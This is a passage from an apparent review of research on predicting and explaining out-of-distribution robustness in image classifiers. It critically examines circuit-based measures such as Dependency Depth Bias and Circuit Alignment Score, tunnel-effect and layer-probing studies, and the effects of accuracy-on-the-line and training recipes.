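| ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 92 / 66 | 96 / 91 | 77 / 29 |

On PACS, the networks fall into two groups. Those that started from random weights average 20% accuracy OOD and those that started from MAE average 24%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. Networks from the other four starting points average between 66% and 70%. Part of the reason is that half of the networks had only their last layer trained. With random starting weights, that layer was a linear classifier on an untrained network's features.

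Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with OOD accuracy. Suppose the 48 networks from the weak starting points average 1.5 on DDB_out and 22% on OOD accuracy, while the other 96 average 3.5 and 68%, and that the score is unrelated to accuracy within either group. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, and the accuracies have standard deviations of 5 percentage points in the weak group and 10 in the other, R² across all 144 networks is still about 0.78. Yet the score would not help a researcher choose between two CLIP networks.

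The rank correlations show that DDB does more than this. If two groups of 48 and 96 networks were completely separated, with no relationship within either group, the rank correlation would be 0.67. The average for DDB_out on PACS is 0.90, so the score must also put networks within the groups in roughly the right order. But the networks in each group have different starting points, and some were trained in full while others only had a new last layer trained. Differences between these subgroups could produce the additional ordering. With six equally large groups in the right order, the rank correlation would reach 0.97 without any relationship inside a group.

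Correlations within a single starting point would be much more informative, because all the networks would then have the same pretraining. The supplement reports only correlations that pool all the networks for a task, although the 24 networks from each starting point would be enough for a first check. The fully trained networks would be best checked separately, since the 12 that had only their last layer trained are identical in all their other layers.

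Another useful comparison would leave out the two weak starting points. On PACS, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k have the highest ID accuracy, at 96.6%, but both kinds of CLIP network are slightly more accurate OOD. A measure that adds information beyond ID accuracy should rank these networks correctly by OOD accuracy, but pooled correlations do not show whether DDB does.

Tracking individual networks during training partly avoids the problem. On all three datasets, DDB_out rose and fell roughly in step with OOD performance. In Peng and colleagues' example, DDB_out rose from 2.6 to 4.1 in a network that generalised well and stayed near −0.9 in one that generalised poorly. This makes it less likely that DDB only reflects how a network was pretrained. But a network improves in many ways as it trains, and its ID accuracy usually rises too, so the match does not show that reliance on deep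 layers explains the better OOD performance.

Good pretraining might improve OOD accuracy by making the later layers more useful, so treating it as mere noise in the comparison would also be too simple. However, these correlations cannot establish that causal link.

### Choosing the measure and its settings

Peng and colleagues used labels to help choose the formula for DDB, although computing it needs none. They based the formula on a contrast between deep and shallow layers that they found by correlating circuits with OOD performance, and then tested DDB on the same tasks. A single ratio leaves less room for overfitting than the full weighted combination for each task, but the reported correlations still partly describe the data used to design the measure.

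The setting τ raises the same issue. Peng and colleagues compared five values by how well the resulting scores correlated with OOD performance. DDB_out was fairly insensitive to the choice, with an average R² between 0.74 and 0.80. DDB_deep was not:

| τ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of DDB_deep | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| R² of DDB_global | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

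The sharp peak at 0.3 is surprising, because a change of 0.1 moves the boundary by only about one layer in a 12-layer network. If deep layers in general carried the signal, neighbouring settings should give similar results. The strong single-task results for DDB_deep, such as the one from photographs to sketches, therefore deserve less weight than those for DDB_out. Applying DDB_deep to a network with a different number of layers would also mean finding a new value for τ, which requires labelled OOD images.

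### One network under different shifts

Comparing networks is a different task from predicting how one network will cope with different images. For the second task, Peng and colleagues introduce the Circuit Shift Score (CSS), which measures how much a network's circuit changes:

CSS = d(R(c_ID), R(c_OOD))

The method extracts one circuit from ID images and one from OOD images, represents both in the same form, and compares them. The most successful version lists all the edge weights in each circuit and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. For example, suppose four edges have weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on ID images. If all four weights halve on OOD images, their order stays the same and the correlation is 1. If they become 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the second edge drops to last place and the correlation falls to 0.4. A lower correlation is a warning that accuracy may have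 fallen.

CSS averaged 0.811 over four datasets, compared with 0.470 for ATC, the best rival, but its lead was not consistent. On ImageNet, with 27 test domains that included blurred and snowy versions of the images, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.961 for CSS and 0.957 for ATC. On PACS it was 0.983 for CSS, but the researchers had made the nine test domains by randomly splitting each of three styles into three parts. Parts of the same style are bound to have similar circuits and accuracies, so this is closer to three data points than to nine.

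CSS does not distinguish between shallow and deep edges. Peng and colleagues had looked for a depth pattern here too, but the totals between layers hardly changed when a network moved to new images, and canonical correlation analysis gave contradictory patterns for different datasets. Individual edges changed throughout the network on satellite images, but mostly in the deep layers on Camelyon17. The evidence from DDB therefore supports the fourth claim only as a comparison between networks, in which the more accurate ones have proportionally heavier deep connections. It does not show that a given network falls back on its shallow layers when it fails.

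### Predictors that do not use depth

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success in predicting OOD accuracy with a measure that ignores deep-layer reliance. This measure, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS), is based on the idea that a robust network should recognise a dog in the same way in a photograph and a painting. If deep-layer reliance were the main internal difference between robust and fragile networks, measures that ignore it should predict OOD accuracy less well.

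Banerjee and colleagues add small trainable modules, called adapters, to a pretrained network whose other weights stay fixed. After training the adapters and a new last layer, they take images of one class from one domain and switch off adapter units one at a time. The units that change the score for that class the most when switched off become the nodes of a circuit. Edges record how much switching off one unit changes the activation of another in the next adapter. This produces a separate circuit for each class in each domain.

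The next step compares the circuits from two domains. A graph kernel, which measures how similar two graphs are on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a similarity Sᵢⱼ between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. With c classes:

CAS = (1/c) Σ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} Sᵢⱼ

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, CAS is 0.5. The score falls if the network processes dogs differently in the two domains or if its circuits for dogs and horses become more alike. On PACS, the average score was 0.62 between photographs and art paintings, and 0.28 between photographs and sketches.

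Banerjee and colleagues tested CAS on 48 networks, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. For each of the four PACS styles, the networks trained on the other three. The average rank correlation between CAS and accuracy on the remaining style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images from the training styles. On two larger datasets, Office-Home and DomainNet, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79.

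This pool of networks also mixes strong and weak designs, but the paper reports the rank correlation separately for networks that share an architecture or a training method, a check that would help with DDB. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.95 within architectures and between 0.89 and 0.96 within training methods. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so differences in pretraining data cannot explain these results.

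CAS measures whether the same connections do the same job in different domains. It cannot measure a preference for deep layers over shallow ones. In a ResNet-50, for instance, the adapters sit after the last three blocks, and the circuit excludes the earlier blocks. In a vision transformer, the adapters follow three layers spread over the later two-thirds of the network, and the score gives no extra weight to the deepest.

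CAS needs more than a network's weights to predict OOD performance, although the abstract presents it as using the weights alone. The adapters have to be trained first, and extracting the circuits requires labelled images from every training domain. CAS does not need images from the target domain, whereas DDB needs unlabelled ones. But CAS does need more than one training domain. With only one, the score compares a network's circuits with themselves, and its rank correlation with OOD accuracy dropped to between 0.39 and 0.52.

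The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. Let m be the true difference in average CAS between two networks, and σ the standard deviation of this difference across domains. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the probability of ranking the two in the wrong order after testing M domains is at most:

σ² / (M m²)

For σ = 0.1 and three domains, the bound is 8% if m is 0.2. If m is 0.05, it is 133%, which rules out nothing. The bound also concerns only the order of the networks by CAS. To conclude anything about accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues have to assume that the more accurate network always has the higher CAS. They acknowledge that they have not proved this, and the rank correlation of 0.88 means it holds only approximately.

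The paper has a theorem for networks that are perfectly accurate in every domain, but it assumes that some images could belong to either domain. The paper's own measurements show almost no overlap between photographs and sketches.

Their comparison with other predictors includes DDB, which has rank correlations of 0.79 on Office-Home and 0.63 on DomainNet. The correlations for accuracy on held-out training-domain images are 0.68 and 0.62, so DDB's lead almost disappears on DomainNet. These would be the first results for DDB on datasets that were not used to design it. Some caution is needed because the values for PACS are so close to those of Peng and colleagues that they may have been copied from the earlier paper, and it is unclear which networks the other values refer to.

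*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* tests whether measurable properties of a whole network, here the geometry of its internal representations, predict later failures. It does not analyse circuits, and it criticises methods that reconstruct a network's mechanisms from the bottom up because they often fail to predict when the network will go wrong. The approach follows medicine, where a blood test can indicate a disease without explaining it. A geometric marker would not need to identify which layers a prediction depends on.

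None of these predictors is known to work equally well under all conditions. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) compares many measures on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and finds that their usefulness depends strongly on the type of shift and the architecture. Measures based on sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly) were among the best in that comparison. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, sharpness explained at most 22% of the variation in OOD accuracy on any PACS task, but up to 58% on Terra Incognita.

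## When do deeper layers generalise worse?

Peng and colleagues' vision transformers tended to be more accurate OOD when their deep connections had more weight. Other researchers have found that a network's last layers are often worse than earlier layers for classifying new kinds of images. These findings may not contradict each other, because most of the other researchers used linear probes, which measure what a layer contains, while Peng and colleagues measured what a network's output depends on.

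### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a probe to every layer of several networks trained on small photographs. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the layers after it the tunnel. The tunnel began at layer 4 of a 13-layer fully connected network and at layer 20 of a 34-layer ResNet.

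The extractor makes the classes linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum can tell them apart. The tunnel then compresses the extractor's output. To measure this compression, the researchers counted the directions in which a layer's activations vary noticeably. In the VGG, the count fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Images of the same class moved closer together, while different classes moved further apart. This shrinks the differences within a class, which a network doesn't need if it only has to sort images into ten classes.

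Those differences can matter for another task. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it, as the number of directions fell. This test measures how well a layer suits a task with new labels. It does not involve a shortcut feature that stops predicting the original labels.

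Adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. The tunnel began at layer 4 in fully connected networks of different depths, and at layer 7 in both a 16-layer and a 19-layer VGG. Its weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their starting values reduced accuracy considerably. A network's output can therefore depend on a layer even when a probe detects nothing that the layer adds.

### What makes the tunnel longer or shorter

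All of these networks learned from images of 32 by 32 pixels, most of them with only ten classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect survives under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 classes from ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes. The OOD datasets included flowers, birds, aircraft, pets and the renditions in ImageNet-R. For each one, they calculated the share of OOD accuracy that the network retains up to its last layer of features:

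retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last layer of features) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

If the best layer supports 80% accuracy and the last one 60%, the network retains 75%. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel (less than 80% retained), 13 a medium one and 8 a weak one, while 4 had practically none. Paired comparisons showed what made the difference:

| Comparison | OOD accuracy retained |
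|---|---|
| No augmentation → random crops and flips of the training images | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| VGG with 11 layers → VGG with 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| VGG that shrinks the image from the first stage → VGG that starts later | 64.9% → 84.4% |
| VGG with 11 layers → ResNet with 34 layers | 87.2% → 62.8% |

Harun and colleagues meant the last comparison to test the effect of having many parameters per training image, but the models also differ in depth and architecture.

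The number of classes had the largest effect on the share retained. With 10,000 training images in every case, networks that learned 100 classes had a much weaker tunnel than networks that learned 10. More images per class made little difference. Telling apart 100 kinds of object presumably requires more of the details that a network can discard when it learns only 10.

Higher resolution helped too, though how much depends on the measure. In one 17-layer VGG, OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9 with images of 32 by 32 pixels and at layer 13 with images of 224 by 224. Across all the pairs, the share retained did not change significantly at 64 by 64 and improved only slightly at higher resolutions. A second measure, which multiplies ID accuracy above chance by OOD accuracy above chance, improved greatly. The share retained compares a network only with itself, so it stays the same if every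 layer improves in proportion.

The result for nominal depth needs the same caution. Going from 11 to 17 layers cut the share retained by 20 points, but the product of the two accuracies fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. Part of the 20-point drop could come from a better middle layer rather than a worse last one.

Harun and colleagues also tested eight popular networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and two ResNet-50s had a weak one. They concluded that the extractor grows as the training images become more diverse, and that with enough diversity it takes up the whole network. They left datasets with built-in shortcuts, such as Waterbirds, to future work.

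The two groups disagree about whether the tunnel is specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the tunnel from the first stage with the one from the second left accuracy on the first five classes at about 92%, so the tunnel seemed to compress any task in the same way. When Harun and colleagues repeated the swap in a ResNet-18 with two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 64% to 38% on small images and from 74% to 54% on large ones. The late layers had learned something specific to their classes on this harder task.

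### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) examined the last layers of networks that rely on a shortcut. According to *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025), their method freezes the whole network except the final linear classifier, which is retrained on images from the target distribution. The retrained network generalises well OOD, so the frozen layers must already have contained the core features.

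In the ten-block example, this amounts to replacing 3b + s with b + 3s. Uselis and Oh repaired a ResNet-50 in this way, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-50 reached 60.0%, although the two networks are not the same. The result agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov, who traced most forgetting of core features to the last layer.

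Last-layer retraining results therefore suggest that deep features are useful out of distribution, even in a network that relies on a shortcut for its predictions, but they do not show that deep features are the most useful ones in the network.

### Classifying from intermediate layers

Uselis and Oh tested whether earlier layers generalise better. They froze publicly available networks that others had trained on each task and fitted a linear classifier to every layer. Unlike in the tunnel experiments, the classes stayed the same and only the images shifted. The researchers discarded everything after the best intermediate layer, so the resulting classifier is a shorter network.

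Uselis and Oh used two designs. In the few-shot design, the new classifier learns from labelled OOD images, as in last-layer retraining. In the zero-shot design, it learns only from the original training images. The second design is not strictly zero-shot, because they still used labelled OOD images to choose the layer.

The table gives worst-group accuracies for ResNets divided into eight layers. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one shortcut.

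| Dataset | New classifier learns from | Last layer of features | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OOD images | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds | ID images | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | ID images | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | ID images | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The two rows for Waterbirds suggest that the last layer still contains information about the bird. With plenty of OOD images, a classifier can learn to identify the bird from the last layer as well as from any other. But a classifier trained on the skewed training images is less reliable when it uses the last layer than when it uses an earlier one.

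Memorisation may explain this. Uselis and Oh compared, at each layer, the average distance between training and test images of one group with the average distance among the group's training images:

sensitivity = |1 − d(training, test) / d(training, training)|

Here d is the mean squared distance between activations. If d is 2 among the training images of blond men and 6 between those images and new images of blond men, the sensitivity is 2. A sensitivity of zero means that new images are as close to the training images as the training images are to each other. For small groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, sensitivity was low in the intermediate layers and higher in the last layer. The network seems to have moved the few training examples of a rare group to a convenient place, but not new members of the group. A classifier fitted to those examples then learns where the memorised images are.

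Some other shifts did reduce the information in the last layer. On handwritten digits whose colour is a shortcut, an earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last by 16.8 percentage points even when the classifier could learn from many OOD images. The lead was 6.3 points on both MultiCelebA and CIFAR-10 with noise and other corruptions, and 1.6 points on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. When the classifier could learn from at most 3% of the OOD images, earlier layers led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27 points on MultiCelebA.

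The layers described as "intermediate" are often late ones. On Waterbirds, layer 7 of 8 reached 86.7% in the zero-shot design, close to the best result. On CelebA, a classifier on layer 5 reached 80.6%. This difference in depth fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that networks encode gender later than the background. If the late layers make gender more prominent, a classifier that stops before them should rely on gender less. Nobody has tested this explanation in the same networks.

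The advantage of earlier layers was much smaller for vision transformers. In the few-shot design, it was 1.1 points on the coloured digits and 1.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10, while on corrupted CIFAR-100 the last layer was 0.2 points better. The advantage was also small under changes of style. In the zero-shot design, earlier layers gained about 2 points on silhouettes and on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, but only 0.34 points on ImageNet-R.

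### Probing vision transformers by layer and module

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, studied one vision transformer in more detail, an 86-million-parameter model pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They froze it and probed each layer on 11 datasets. The deep layers worked well on photographs of flowers. On harder datasets, such as CIFAR-10 with added noise, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, and it fell more steeply on datasets they considered further from the pretraining images.

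They then finetuned the network (continued its training) on each dataset and repeated the probes. This time the last layers were the best on every dataset. The frozen last layers had suited the pretraining task, and finetuning adapted them to the new one, so depth had not made them permanently unsuitable.

The researchers could not measure the distance between pretraining and test images, so they ranked the datasets by shift indirectly, using the accuracy of the finetuned network. A dataset that is difficult for other reasons, such as blurred images, would also rank as far from the pretraining images.

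Researchers can also attach a probe at several points inside a transformer layer, though they usually use the layer's output. Odonnat and colleagues compared the output with seven points inside the layer, including the activations in the middle of the small fully connected network, where each patch has four times as many numbers as at the output. On sketches, the best probe on these activations scored 34.9%, compared with 33.0% for the best probe on a layer's output. On pets, the best output probe did better, scoring 89.2% compared with 83.5%.

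*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the work to 15 vision models and 18 datasets. It found that the best location was most often inside the final layer rather than at its output. The middle activations performed best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. Switching to a different module within the last layer usually helped more than switching to the output of a different layer. Some of what the last layers appear to lose is therefore still available inside them.

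The larger study averages the activations of all patches, whereas the earlier one uses a single summary token that the transformer adds to the patches. This may be one reason the final layer does better in the larger study.

The choice of layer mattered more when the test images differed from the training images. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted images from the same ten classes. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer to probe was closer to the middle of the network. Models with more pretraining gained less from choosing a better layer to probe. The researchers describe these patterns as observational, since the models also differ in design, training objective and data quality.

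They also report that the gain from the best location rises with the difficulty of the dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly because they measure difficulty by the error of the standard probe, and a probe that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. For a supervised transformer with 307 million parameters, probing at the best location removed 53% of the errors on flowers but only 7% of those on Quickdraw, a dataset of hand-drawn doodles, although the gains in accuracy were similar (5.4 and 4.1 points).

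The finding that deep layers of pretrained transformers do worse under shift seems to conflict with the work of Harun and colleagues, who found no tunnel in most ImageNet networks. Different datasets may explain the conflict. Harun and colleagues used mostly ordinary photographs of objects, and when Odonnat and colleagues probed deep layers on such images, those layers also did well. The clearest losses were on noisy or corrupted images and on drawings.

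### Two results about nominal depth

Other studies compare whole networks of different sizes. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, states that deeper transformers often perform worse than shallower ones, but his accuracy figures do not show this. On ImageNet, probes on the last layer scored 78.8% for the small model and 84.2% for the base model, which both have 12 layers, and 85.5% for the large model, which has 24.

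In a well-trained classifier, the average activations of the classes tend to spread out evenly. This was the pattern that did not improve steadily with model size. Krishna Kumar measured the deviation from a perfectly even arrangement as 3.4 for the small model, 1.7 for the base model and 4.2 for the large one, so an even arrangement is evidently not the same thing as good accuracy. Another table in the paper gives different values, with the small model ranked last.

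The class also became readable later in the large model, which needed 19 layers to reach 59% accuracy, while the base model needed 9. Relative to total depth, the difference is small, at 79% of the way through the large model and 75% of the way through the base model. All the tests used ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show how nominal depth affects OOD accuracy.

The robustness track of Mouse vs. AI, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, did involve a shift. A simulated agent had to find a sphere in a three-dimensional world, using small greyscale images. The score is the average of its success rates in ordinary conditions and in altered ones, such as fog. The winning team, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, reports these results:

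| Network | Ordinary conditions | Altered conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with normalised input and a gating module | 96.8% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Two layers, plain | 94.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, 4 layers | 91.4% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| ResNet, 24 layers | 81.0% | 51.0% | 66.0% |

Pham and colleagues attribute the deepest network's poor score to overfitting. But that network also did worst in ordinary conditions, so it had learned the basic task less well than the others. Deep networks are often unstable in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled images. The normalisation step, which helps with changes in brightness, was tested only on the shallow network and accounts for most of the gap between the top two rows.

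The task may also favour shallow networks. Pham and colleagues suggest that finding a sphere requires little of the processing needed to recognise objects in photographs. If two layers are enough to compute the core feature, the depth explanation does not predict that more layers would help. Neither of these studies measured reliance on deep layers.

### One network in which both findings hold

Extending the ten-block example shows how a network can depend on its deep layers and still have a last layer that is poor for another task. As before, block 2 computes the background b, and block 8 computes the bird's shape s. Block 5 now computes k, which is +1 for a hooked beak and −1 for a straight one. Both beaks are equally common in all four groups of images, so k does not help to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Block 10 subtracts k, so only b and s reach the last layer.

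Compare two versions of this network on images in which half the birds of each kind appear on each background:

| | Answers by b + 3s | Answers by 3b + s |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on waterbird or landbird | 100% | 50% |
| Change in score if block 8 is off | 3 | 1 |
| Change in score if block 2 is off | 1 | 3 |
| Probe for the beak after block 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for the beak after block 10 | 50% | 50% |

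Comparing the two columns shows the result of Peng and colleagues, that the version that relies more on a deep block is more accurate OOD. Reading down either column shows the tunnel effect, in which the last block removes information that a new task needs. Probe studies of this effect compare layers within a network on new labels, whereas Dependency Depth Bias compares networks on the labels they learned.

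Results with unchanged labels are harder to reconcile, but some of them fit the example. Suppose block 10 merges b and s into the single number 3b + s. Waterbirds then have a value of 4 on water and −2 on land, and landbirds have 2 on water and −4 on land. No threshold separates the two kinds of bird, so retraining the last layer cannot repair the network, although a probe after block 9 would still classify every bird correctly. If block 10 computes b + 3s instead, waterbirds have values of 4 and 2, landbirds have −2 and −4, and a threshold of zero separates them.

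Compression therefore does the most damage in a network that already relies on the shortcut. Real networks seem to fall between these cases. Last-layer retraining restores nearly everything on Waterbirds, while the last layer of the ResNet had lost much on the coloured digits.

Circuit measures can also mislead in the merged version. Everything that reaches the output now comes from block 10, so the direct connections to the output indicate heavy reliance on a deep layer even if that layer mainly passes on information about the background.

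### Where the evidence still conflicts

The zero-shot results of Uselis and Oh still count against any general claim that using more layers improves OOD generalisation. Their networks had fully learned the task and the labels stayed the same, yet a classifier that stopped at an earlier layer did better. Odonnat and colleagues found that the last layers were best after finetuning, but this does not resolve the conflict, because they tested the network on the same kind of images it was finetuned on.

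The conflict may mostly concern convolutional networks. Uselis and Oh found large gains in ResNets but only small ones in transformers, and Peng and colleagues tested only transformers. Differences in training data could also contribute, since the ResNets with the largest gains were trained on datasets with strong shortcuts, whereas researchers did not control the shortcuts in PACS, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita.

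In half of Peng and colleagues' networks, only the last layer learned the task, and the features before it stayed frozen. Odonnat and colleagues found that with frozen features of this kind, middle layers were better under strong shifts. Peng and colleagues always took the answer from the end of the network, so they could not tell whether an earlier exit would have been more accurate.

Researchers could address both points with one experiment. In several networks with the same pretraining, they would measure Dependency Depth Bias and the OOD accuracy gained by classifying from an earlier layer. If late layers reduce OOD accuracy mainly when they pass on a shortcut, the gain should be largest in the networks with the lowest Dependency Depth Bias. If the gain is just as large in the networks with the highest Dependency Depth Bias, late layers reduce OOD accuracy even in the networks that depend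 on them most.

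## What else could explain why some networks are more robust?

Networks that rely more on their deep layers may also be better at the original task, use different features, or have been trained on more varied images or with a different objective. Each of these could explain a difference in OOD accuracy. Some would make the depth explanation unnecessary, while others could affect accuracy by changing how much a network relies on its deep layers. For instance, more varied training images might make the later layers more useful.

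### Better classifiers may be better everywhere

When researchers plot the OOD accuracy of many networks against their ID accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The slope and height of the line depend on the two datasets. A network's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the value the line predicts from its ID accuracy. *Models Out Of Line*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, studied the rare networks that lie above the line and so have positive effective robustness.

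Suppose that the line for some pair of datasets, in percentage points, is:

OOD accuracy = 1.2 × ID accuracy − 40

| Network | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| C | 75% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Network B is the most accurate OOD, but its higher ID accuracy accounts for its whole lead over A. Only C does better than its ID accuracy suggests. (In practice, researchers often fit the line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.)

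According to Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, only a few methods had produced networks like C. One is pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. Another is altering the training images to imitate the expected shift. The third is pretraining on a larger and more diverse dataset, then using the network without further training, finetuning it only partly, or averaging its weights with those of a finetuned copy.

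The line also fits some shifts much better than others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pruned three kinds of convolutional network to different degrees and compared their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on shifted images. With traditional pruning, ID accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on images of altered brightness and 85% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of natural photographs. It explained only 51% for blurred images, 44% for pixelated ones and 16% for images with Gaussian noise. With another pruning method, the line for Gaussian noise sloped downwards on average, so networks with higher ID accuracy tended to be less accurate on noisy images. No measure they tried, including ID accuracy, was consistently the best predictor.

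ID accuracy clearly competes with the depth explanation, but it cannot account for all of Peng and colleagues' results. Let r_D be the correlation of Dependency Depth Bias with OOD accuracy, r_I that of ID accuracy with OOD accuracy, and r_DI the correlation between the two predictors. After adjusting for ID accuracy, the remaining correlation between Dependency Depth Bias and OOD accuracy is:

(r_D − r_I r_DI) / √((1 − r_I²)(1 − r_DI²))

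The remaining correlation is positive whenever r_D is larger than r_I, because r_DI cannot exceed 1. The output version of the score had the higher R² in 23 of the 26 tasks, so in those tasks it must contain some information that ID accuracy lacks. For PACS, the average R² values correspond to an r_D of about 0.93 and an r_I of about 0.88. If r_DI were 0.9, the remaining correlation would be about 0.66. Part of it could come from a curved relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, which a straight line would not capture.

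### Pretraining data and training recipe

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of training methods. It measures nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers. It tests OOD robustness on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets that show objects with altered textures, as edges or as silhouettes. A network's robustness score is the geometric mean of five ratios, each of which is its accuracy on one of these sets divided by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

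A network can raise this ratio just by becoming a better classifier, without gaining any effective robustness. In the example above, A has a ratio of 50/75, or 0.67, and B has 62/85, or 0.73, although both lie exactly on the line.

Hesse and colleagues compared groups of networks with matching or similar architectures. The table shows group averages. Shape bias, in the last column, is the share of decisions based on an object's shape rather than its texture, when the two conflict:

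| Comparison | Networks per group | ID accuracy | OOD robustness | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ImageNet → ImageNet-21k | 14 | 82% → 84% | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Transformer, ImageNet → ImageNet-21k | 16 | 81% → 84% | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
| Supervised → adversarial training | 11 | 82% → 74% | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.29 → 0.72 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, only last layer trained on labels | 13 | 81% → 75% | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
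| Supervised → self-supervised, then fully finetuned | 25 | 81% → 84% | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| Supervised → 600-epoch recipe | 19 | 79% → 80% | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| Convolutional → transformer | 46 | 81% → 81% | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| Supervised → vision-language | 24 | 81% → 74% | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.56 |

Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to fool the network. Self-supervised training needs no labels, and vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images.

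Results from the 600-epoch recipe are strong evidence that ID accuracy alone does not explain OOD robustness. The recipe combines long training with modern optimisers and altered training images. Networks trained with it gained one point of ID accuracy but lost two-fifths of their OOD robustness. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the recipe fits networks too closely to the training distribution.

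The gain from self-supervised training followed by finetuning is harder to attribute to a single cause, because these networks often had more pretraining data too. A ViT-B/16 pretrained as a masked autoencoder on ImageNet alone scored 0.58, barely above its supervised counterpart's 0.56. But Hiera-B, another self-supervised transformer that used only ImageNet, scored 0.76.

Vision-language models were about as accurate on the five OOD sets as on ordinary photographs. One reason is that their training data contain drawings and other renditions, so these sets are not fully OOD for them. Hesse and colleagues argue that language also helps, noting that 14 of the 15 networks with the highest OOD accuracy were vision-language models. The best vision-language model reached 87%, while the best network without language, a DINOv2 model, reached 79%. However, the DINOv2 model was pretrained on 142 million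 images and several of the vision-language models on between 400 million and 2 billion, so the comparison does not separate the effect of captions from that of additional data.

The study also measured how much networks rely on the background. It replaced the background of each object with one from either the same class or a random class, and recorded the difference in accuracy. Across all 326 networks, those with a smaller difference tended to be more robust OOD. But in the matched comparison, vision-language models and their supervised counterparts scored the same on this measure, despite the large gap in OOD robustness. A network can evidently be more robust to renditions without relying less on the background.

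Across all 326 networks, OOD robustness rose with ID accuracy, shape bias and the number of parameters. Some other correlations depended on the choice of networks. Adversarial robustness (accuracy on images altered to fool the network) had a rank correlation of 0.69 with OOD robustness in a pool resembling one from an earlier study, but no significant correlation with it across the full set. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks, though the negative correlation appeared only in those trained on ImageNet, not ImageNet-21k. ID accuracy and shape bias were strongly correlated among convolutional networks but only weakly among transformers.

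Peng and colleagues measured Dependency Depth Bias in only one transformer design, so its correlation with OOD accuracy might also change across a wider range of networks. Pretraining could improve robustness independently of depth or by making networks rely more on deep layers, and their six starting points cannot separate these possibilities. The networks in the 600-epoch comparison would make a good test because they have matching architectures and almost the same ID accuracy. A large difference in their Dependency Depth Bias would suggest that the training recipe improves robustness at least partly through the use of deep layers.

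### Texture and shape

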